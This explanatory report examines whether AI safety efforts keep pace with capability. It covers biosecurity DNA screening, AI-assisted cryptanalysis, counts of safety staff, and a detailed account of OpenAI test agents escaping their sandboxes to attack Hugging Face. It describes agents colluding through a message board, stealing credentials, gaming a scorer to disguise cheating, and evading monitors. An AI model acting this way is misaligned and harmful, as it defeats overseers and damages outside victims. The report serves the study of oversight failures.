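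Admirers value Asilomar because the scientists acted before there was proof of danger and loosened the rules when they learned more. Critics object that the people who wanted to do the research also wrote the rules, with hardly anyone from outside involved. The organisers left ethics and biological weapons out of the discussion, and many participants hoped to keep legislators away. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier work. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it because he thought the dangers were imaginary.

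Nobody can say how many accidents Asilomar prevented, since the work turned out to be safer than its critics had feared. Asilomar shows more clearly that researchers can pause their work when they are few, they know each other and little money is at stake. Berg wrote in 2008 that regulation has to come early, before corporate scientists dominate a field, but leading AI research already takes place mostly inside companies.

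The most dangerous biological work of that period was going on elsewhere, in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came into force a month after Asilomar, with the Soviet Union as one of its three official guardians. By then the Soviet Union had begun a large expansion of the programme, using the new genetics among other methods. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

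In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The wind carried the spores away from most of the city's roughly one million inhabitants. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. A defector described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible for the outbreak. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The United States rejected a proposal for inspections in 2001, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

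### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it from a digital sequence. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into something physical. In 2009, several leading suppliers agreed to check their customers and compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences, although no law required them to.

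AI exposed a weakness in these checks. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that a Microsoft-led team had used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer. The screening software missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The team then worked with four DNA companies to repair the software, according to a summary reproduced in Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*. GlobalSpec reports that the repaired software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody knows how well the proteins would have worked, because the sequences were only predictions.

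Researchers found a failure in their own safeguard, diagnosed it and repaired it without harming anyone, because they anticipated an attack and tried one themselves first. The 3 percent still matters. An expert also described a harder task to the Science Media Centre: the software looks for relatives of known dangerous proteins, but it may one day have to recognise harmful ones that resemble nothing in nature.

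A repair also helps only at companies that screen. Monrad (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aims for more than 80 percent of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030. Some suppliers may still skip these checks more than twenty years after the voluntary agreement.

Governments have started to make screening compulsory. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA") that a US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen. The rules phase in over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST, the US standards agency that must carry out the rules, would get enough money.

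Like the guidelines that followed Asilomar, the U.S. DNA screening policy covers only people who take federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to cover the rest and says the legal text is already written. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found that the industry supports putting screening into law. She suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep American customers. A company that screens carefully has good reason to want a law, because without one it bears a cost that careless rivals avoid.

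### Cryptography

Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and state secrets. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, and in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough one could solve the main problems used in encryption. Nobody has built such a machine yet.

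NIST began choosing replacements in 2015, according to NIST (2024). It assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries and published three finished standards in August 2024. Cryptographers tried to break each other's entries and sometimes succeeded. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one surviving candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Hardly anyone was relying on it yet, so the failure did little harm. Many independent people invented these safeguards, as the optimists would expect, but a government agency set the task, ran the contest and chose the winners.

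In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Mythos helped researchers seriously weaken HAWK, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK is a candidate scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and no system in use depended on it. Two further findings became public within a week of each other, and people easily confused them.

Anthropic published one of them in full. It concerns lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main new standards. A group of outside cryptographers examined it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer, and even against the smallest versions of the standards it would take far more than 2^1000 operations, which no conceivable machine could perform. But it shows that scaling up the standards in a certain way would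 add less security than cryptographers had believed, and the group expects better attacks soon. The group advised everyone to keep switching to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the details of the other finding secret. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new standards, which use different mathematics. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*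 (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or said whether the flaws break them outright.

The response was quick. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American systems to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, after previously expecting to need several more years. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) moved its target date from 2029 to 2027.

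They could move quickly because replacements were ready, though NIST had begun the work with quantum computers in mind. The timing was also lucky. The cryptographer Matthew Green had written in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (codebreaking), as quoted in Willison (2026). If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2014, there would have been no finished standards to switch to.

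The preparation also has gaps. The two main standards rely on the same family of mathematics, and the backup for exchanging keys is unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). CIRG recommends standardising more designs based on different mathematics and building systems that can switch between them. Wildavsky wanted a variety of energy sources for the same reason.

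Installing the new standards takes years as well. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that about 73 percent of human connections to Cloudflare use them to agree on a secret key, but those connections still prove a website's identity the old way. The new standards also can't protect messages that spies have already recorded, and the NSA advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. The work is still unfinished thirty-two years after Shor's discovery, even though no industry has fought the change as carmakers fought airbags.

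### How the four compare

| | Scarce materials | Who could do harm | Can others see a violation? | Can defences come first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Governments | Tests, yes; secret plants, sometimes only after years | Hardly; governments rely on deterrence |
| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients, many with ordinary uses | Governments and a few organised groups | Attacks, yes; hidden stocks, rarely | For soldiers, yes; for civilians, hardly |
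| Biological weapons | Few, though many users must order DNA | Governments and perhaps small groups | Rarely | Partly, with screening and vaccines |
| Codebreaking | None for a mathematical attack | Anyone with enough skill or a good enough AI | Almost never | Yes, if replacements are ready |

Nuclear weapons require scarce material that inspectors can weigh, which made them easier to control. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such material to track and no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's depositaries, violated it on a huge scale for almost two decades.

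Codebreaking looks worst on the first three counts. Britain read Germany's Enigma messages during the Second World War and kept this secret until the 1970s. Yet defenders can prepare for codebreaking better than for the other three threats, because a bank can change its encryption without the attacker's consent, whereas a treaty works only if the dangerous parties join and obey it. Four cases cannot prove a rule, but they are a reason to ask whether a safeguard for AI needs an adversary's cooperation.

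### Where AI fits

**Scarce materials.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Advocates of international AI controls compare these chips to enriched uranium because governments can count them and restrict their export. The comparison is weaker after training, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy and run with far less computing than it took to train. Chips also have many more legitimate buyers than enriched uranium, and a given level of ability costs less to train every year, whereas physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Chip controls can therefore delay frontier development but do little about models already in circulation.

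**Number of actors.** Few companies train frontier models, perhaps no more than there are nuclear states, so an agreement among them is conceivable. Many more people can misuse a model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that more people would be able to carry out attacks as AI took over work that once required human labour and expertise. A developer can refuse or ban users of a model that it runs on its own computers, but not once it releases the model for download. In the number of actors involved, AI resembles nuclear technology during training and biology or codebreaking afterwards.

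**Visibility.** Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, power and cooling. It is harder to see what they are used for, because the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that use AI to be hard to trace to a culprit. Some failures do become public, such as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. But the world knows of the secret cryptographic weaknesses only because two companies chose to report them, and another finder might have told nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing such research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

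AI may make some violations easier to check. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out that anyone can test a complete codebreaking attack by running it, and that computer-checked proofs can help with subtler results. Such checks help only after somebody has disclosed the attack.

The optimists' case is strongest where defenders can prepare before an attack. AI can find flaws in software for the people who will fix them, and it can test DNA screening or encryption before criminals do. CIRG counts Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on one class of lattice systems as evidence that those systems are sound. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

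The same letter warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). It listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Even Cloudflare, which spent almost a decade helping to push the industry towards the new encryption, has not finished its own switch. A hospital that starts now would need ready-made replacements, equipment that can accept them and somebody to pay for the work.

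Preparing for an AI that escapes control is harder still. Cryptographers could describe exactly what a quantum computer would do to each system, then choose mathematical problems it should not be able to solve. Nobody can describe as precisely what a highly capable AI might try.

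## Are more people working on AI safety than on AI capability?

Huang told Quick that ten times as many people are keeping AI "guardrailed and safe and not hallucinating and producing useful work" as are making it smarter, according to the Milken Institute transcript. (A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact.) His claim covers more than safety, since it includes work on making AI accurate and useful. He gave no source. He had just said that ten times as many people work on making cars safer as on making them faster, so he may have meant only "many more".

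The claim matters even if taken loosely, because it was most of his answer to Hinton's estimate that AI might end human existence. If a large majority of people working on AI did work on safety, that would also suggest that companies have weaker incentives to neglect safety than the economic models imply.

### Counting safety workers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is probably the most detailed public count. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers did technical AI safety work in 2025, such as testing models or studying how they work inside, and that another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks. Its author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

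The author listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The final figure for each organisation was "an intuitive guess".

This method misses people who work on safety at organisations not known for it, and people who spend only part of their time on it. The list has 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. Another noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the earlier post to over 100 in the new one. This commenter reasoned that if the author keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, the current count may be 50 to 100 percent too low. The author replied that part of the increase came from a change of method. The list also overcounts, because some of the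 groups on it, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, study much besides severe failures.

There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. If the growth rates in the post have held, at 21 percent a year for technical workers and about 30 percent for the others, there would now be roughly 730 technical workers and 650 others.

### What would ten to one require?

Nobody publishes a count of the people who make AI more capable. A rough substitute is OpenAI's whole staff, about 3,000 people in 2025 according to a figure cited by a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. This includes lawyers and salespeople but leaves out every other AI company, so it is probably too low, which favours Huang's claim.

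| Who counts as a safety worker | Number | Safety workers to capability workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical workers in the 2025 count | 600 | 1 to 5 |
| Technical and non-technical workers | 1,100 | 1 to 2.7 |
| The same, if the true number is twice as high | 2,200 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Number needed for Huang's ratio | 30,000 | 10 to 1 |

The conclusion hardly depends on the figure of 3,000. For 1,100 safety workers to outnumber capability workers ten to one, only 110 people in the world could be making AI smarter.

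Huang was using a broader definition, and there is a reasonable case for one. People lower the chance or the harm of a failure when they filter out instructions for fraud, test whether a medical model gives reliable answers, keep hackers out of a data centre or check that a product obeys the law. Some of this work is also relevant to the worst dangers. Good security makes it harder to steal a powerful model, and a filter that blocks advice on fraud may also block advice on making a pathogen.

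Even so, the broad definition doesn't produce a ten-to-one ratio inside a frontier developer. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) unofficially puts Anthropic's total staff at roughly 5,000. At that size, Huang's ratio would allow only about 450 people to work on making models smarter, and everyone else, including accountants, would have to count as a safety worker. If 1,500 people worked on capability, which is a guess, the ratio would be 2.3 to 1 even if every other employee counted as a safety worker.

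Huang's ten-to-one ratio could be right if the count includes companies that use AI. Banks, hospitals and software firms employ many people in security, testing and compliance, and 30,000 of them may well spend their time on AI. But many of the same companies also employ engineers who connect models to new tools and train them for new tasks. Those engineers make AI more capable, so they count as capability workers. The ratio is therefore possible only if one counts safety workers across the whole economy but capability workers at only a few developers.

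His phrase "producing useful work" is another problem because it covers work that also improves capability. An engineer who teaches a model to write code that runs is making it more useful, which Huang counts as safety, but is also making it smarter. Reducing hallucinations likewise makes a model both safer and more capable, because it gets more facts right. If enough people count on both sides, the ratio is not very informative about safety.

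The narrow count is more relevant to Hinton's warning about human extinction, because work such as stopping a chatbot from misquoting a refund policy does little to reduce that risk.

### What companies reveal about their spending

Frontier developers' financial accounts also don't show whether more people work on safety than on capability. The research group Epoch AI breaks down the spending of three AI companies, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else. It has no separate category for safety, and it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

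Anthropic has published a more useful figure. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the rest went to capability, the ratio of safety to capability was about one to sixteen. Safety's share would have to be 91 percent to match Huang's ratio.

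The 6 percent is the company's own estimate for a single week, and it depends on what the company counts as safety. Computing power is also a poor guide to the number of people. Training a large model takes a huge number of chips and writing a safety policy takes almost no computing power, so the share of a company's staff working on safety could be much larger than the share of its chips used for it.

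Computing power has the advantage that outsiders may be able to check it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. If other developers did the same and all used one definition of safety, people could compare the companies.

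OpenAI's best-known recent figure is for the computing it uses to monitor models at work. In August 2026, the company said that new safety monitoring had added about 20 percent to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a job that used to need 100 chips now needs 120, monitoring accounts for about 17 percent of the total. That is a substantial share, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on safety research, or that OpenAI cares three times as much about safety as Anthropic does.

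Published research is easier to count but harder to interpret. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share about safety had grown at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

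Commenters found serious problems with this analysis. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look small. Most importantly, companies rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its models, but many still publish their safety work. So safety could make up half of a company's publications but only a small part of its work.

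### What a headcount misses

A small field can sometimes solve a large problem. In the discussion of the 2025 count, its author said that about 2,000 researchers worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine and about 3,000 on the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA. These figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. By that standard, AI safety might need a few thousand good people, however many work on capability. A commenter replied that having too few would be much worse than having too many.

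The comparison with vaccine development is encouraging up to a point. Vaccine researchers could test in a trial whether they had succeeded, but AI safety researchers have no agreed test for whether a highly capable model will stay under control. Better-funded teams also keep improving the models, a problem vaccine researchers did not have with the virus.

Adding people also brings diminishing returns. If progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would make only about three times as much progress. Safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 newcomers to finish their training in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the whole field by the 2025 count. But senior researchers who could supervise them are scarce, and not all of the newcomers will stay.

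Where people work matters too. Only 85 of the roughly 600 technical workers in the 2025 count, or one in seven, were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Even if the true number is several times higher, most people outside those companies can study a frontier model only as far as its developer lets them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It spent about 11 weeks using internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up research there. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence, other researchers can't check METR's work, however many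 of them there are.

Counting people is less informative now that AI does some of the research. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Wheatley says that leading means making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing in the July week. That is twice the share for safety, though the two may overlap because AI can also work on safety.

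Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and AI doubles the capability researchers' output but increases the safety researchers' output by only 50%. The company then gets about 13 times as much capability work as safety work, up from ten times, even though its staff hasn't changed.

AI could also speed up safety research more than capability research, if safety researchers made better use of it. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the speed-up METR found was in "well specified tasks". Anthropic was improving its models' ability at these tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Capability researchers often have a clear target, such as a higher test score. Finding out whether a model is hiding something is much harder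 to specify, so AI may help less with it. Companies can partly offset this by deciding what their AI researchers work on. Anthropic has discussed options including limiting the computing power AI research agents can use and reserving some for safety.

### Is safety catching up?

Optimists can accept these numbers and reply that the field grows as the dangers become concrete. This is Pichai's argument applied to hiring, and some evidence supports it. By the post's estimates, the number of safety workers rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40 percent a year. Google Scholar, an academic search engine, listed 45 researchers under AI governance in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025.

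Concern has also spread to people who build the models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. There were about as many signatories as safety workers counted in 2025, though signing a statement takes little time and most signatories presumably continued in their usual jobs.

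Campaign money has also moved toward AI safety, though it can only help pass laws and doesn't pay for research. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that, three weeks before the November 2026 elections, the fund had just reported a quarter without new donations, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force.

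The growth in safety staff looks less impressive when compared with the growth in AI capability work. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. From figures like these, the commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guessed that the capability field grows by 30 to 40 percent a year. Total safety staff would then be keeping pace, but part of their 40 percent growth came from including organisations that the 2022 count had left out. The post's estimate for technical safety workers is 21 percent a year, well below the guess for capability. If both rates continued, the number of capability workers for each technical safety worker would double in about five to ten years.

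Huang's ratio is a long way off. Even if companies hired no more capability workers and safety staff kept growing by 40 percent a year from 1,100, safety staff would take about ten years to outnumber the 3,000 capability workers ten to one.

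## Do AI monitors and company safety practices work so far?

A large safety staff doesn't guarantee safe systems, and the events of 2026 are better evidence of results. That year, several companies' AI agents escaped from the test environments meant to contain them. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. When it first took responsibility, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off some of the protections in its products to see the most the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes without open internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work alone.

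The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution. Agents that got stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and attacked outside companies to look for anything that might help. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, to investigate. They identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages in all, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

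The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

No human told the agents to carry out the attack, and some refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Another had similar doubts but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

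OpenAI, Axios and Forlini give these dates for the warnings and the response:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide the test can continue |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI removes the agents' access, rebuilds the affected system and restarts its tests |
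| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the attack, announces it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |

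Safety practices partly worked at detecting the problem but failed to diagnose it. The victim detected the attack before the company that caused it did. OpenAI had seen warning signs in May and June, but the managers who handled the outage in July did not know what the message board meant.

Outside investigators improved on OpenAI's explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had reached an answer.

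The companies published a lot of information within six weeks. Hugging Face released a detailed technical account in late July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and METR called this access an excellent precedent.

But OpenAI chose the investigators and asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings of May and June. Air crash investigators, by contrast, don't need the airline's permission to examine the months before a crash. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also omits the instructions the company gave the agents.

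### Safeguards OpenAI had but did not use

OpenAI already had a safety monitor that might have prevented the break-in. The monitor checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works, a method called chain-of-thought monitoring. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

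That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. The company also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they agree with Huang's claim that better monitoring and containment would have prevented the incidents so far.

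OpenAI announced these changes in August:

| Safeguard | During the July tests | After the August changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Not running | Compulsory when models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved, use tools in training or tests |
| Isolation | Agents got around it | More isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access |
| Response to an alert | Staff on call could let a test continue | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
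| Training for impossible tasks | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating | More rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |

OpenAI did not need a scientific breakthrough for most of these safeguards, and it could have run the monitor in June. The optimists predict that people will invent safeguards. In this case people already had, but OpenAI had not applied them to its most dangerous tests.

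Monitoring also has weaknesses that wider use won't fix. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described several gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in place on 21 July. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's main new safeguard relies on visible reasoning, so the company may have to replace or supplement it as models improve.

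### Nvidia's container and guard

Nvidia released its own response, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September. The first of its two parts, OpenShell, puts an agent in a container and limits the files, tools, networks and passwords it can reach. The business running the agent sets the rules, and OpenShell enforces them while the agent works. Nvidia had previewed it in March, four months before the break-in.

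The second part, Sentry, is new. It monitors the agent from a separate Nvidia chip and cuts the agent off if it tries to leave the container. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said Sentry can do this "in milliseconds". Sentry also looks for groups of agents that work together to get around a block, according to Reuters' *Nvidia releases AI safety software it says could have stopped Hugging Face* (2026).

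An agent that takes over a computer may be able to switch off or mislead a monitor on the same computer. In July, OpenAI's agents could read secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Sentry should be harder to reach because it runs on a separate chip, though an agent might still find a flaw in it.

Boitano told reporters that, "from what we know", the platform "could have stopped the breach" if frontier developers had been using it early on to test their models. That condition is important because OpenAI makes a similar claim about the monitor it wasn't running.

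Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Nvidia's claim. The most direct test would put the same research model inside Nvidia's container, but only OpenAI could allow that, because it has encrypted the model and restricted access to it. Outsiders could still run similar tests with other models.

OpenShell has had serious flaws of its own. On 25 August, a month before the launch, Nvidia released fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in OpenShell and a related product, according to Security NEXT's Japanese report *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and one of those could let software escape from the container. Nvidia deserves credit for fixing them before the launch. But OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, and its agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. Sentry is meant for such cases, so its reliability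 matters more than OpenShell's.

More than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were using Nvidia's security platform for AI agents at its launch, according to company figures in ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). In October the company added a design that combines hardware and software to help businesses control their agents (Pogorelec, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, 2026).

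It is less clear whether the platform is used in the places where agents escaped. A bank that uses it contains only its own agents, not a research model at OpenAI. Anthropic is a launch partner, but Boitano would not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI planned to use the platform to monitor training, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026).

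### How far the browser comparison holds

Huang argues that sealed containers will protect people from harmful agents as they did from harmful websites. Web browsers are a fair example of successful trial and error. Billions of people now visit unfamiliar websites every day, and few get a virus just by opening a page.

But Google didn't launch Chrome, one of the first major browsers to isolate web pages this way, until 2008, more than a decade after the web became popular. Browsers also still need constant repair. Security NEXT's news listings for August 2026 include a version of Chrome that fixed 327 weaknesses. Most of those probably didn't involve the isolation, but Chrome's safety clearly depends on finding and fixing flaws as well as on isolating pages.

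Agents are harder to contain than web pages because they need more access. A browser can deny a news page almost all access, including to your files, and the page will still work. People pay for an agent because it can read their email, change their code or spend their money, so tighter restrictions make it less useful.

Somebody therefore has to decide what each agent may do. *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (Chan and D’Innocenzio, 2026) quotes an email from Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who called Nvidia's platform a "step in the right direction." But he said traditional security methods still can't settle which rules to give the platform. The agent described earlier, which pays a firm's invoices and falls for a criminal's hidden instructions, can send the money to a thief without leaving its container,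 because it has permission to make payments.

An agent can also look for a way out by itself. OpenAI's agents kept trying new approaches and told each other what worked, whereas a harmful web page follows instructions that somebody wrote beforehand. OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system on 8 July, a repair that would have stopped an ordinary virus for months, but agents were back on the internet the same day.

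A container does not change what the agent tries to do. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. Huang's approach deals mainly with security. If models keep getting better at finding software flaws, developers who rely on containment alone will have to improve their containers at least as fast.

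Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein in September that if labs truly had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*. He does not think labs are in that position, and told Fortune in October that AI was "completely in our control".

By then there had been more failures. OpenAI's models had breached an Australian government system and tried to get into dozens of American government and university websites, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models. Huang can say that each company contained its models poorly, but he hasn't said how many such failures would change his mind.

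### Do companies keep their safety promises?

Frontier developers' safety frameworks are meant to prevent such failures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish one. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests its models against these thresholds and must add stronger safeguards before releasing a model that crosses one.

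Most of the rules apply to release, but the July break-in and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta happened before release. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous if the model has them. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long cyberattacks, a result OpenAI cited in its first statement on Hugging Face. The institute's test did not show whether OpenAI's sandbox would contain the model.

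Companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more careful than that rival, but the clause still lets the least careful company influence the others. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework and published one that August.

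In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues assessed how well 16 companies, including Nvidia, had kept the eight promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They turned each promise into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. For the promise to protect models from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

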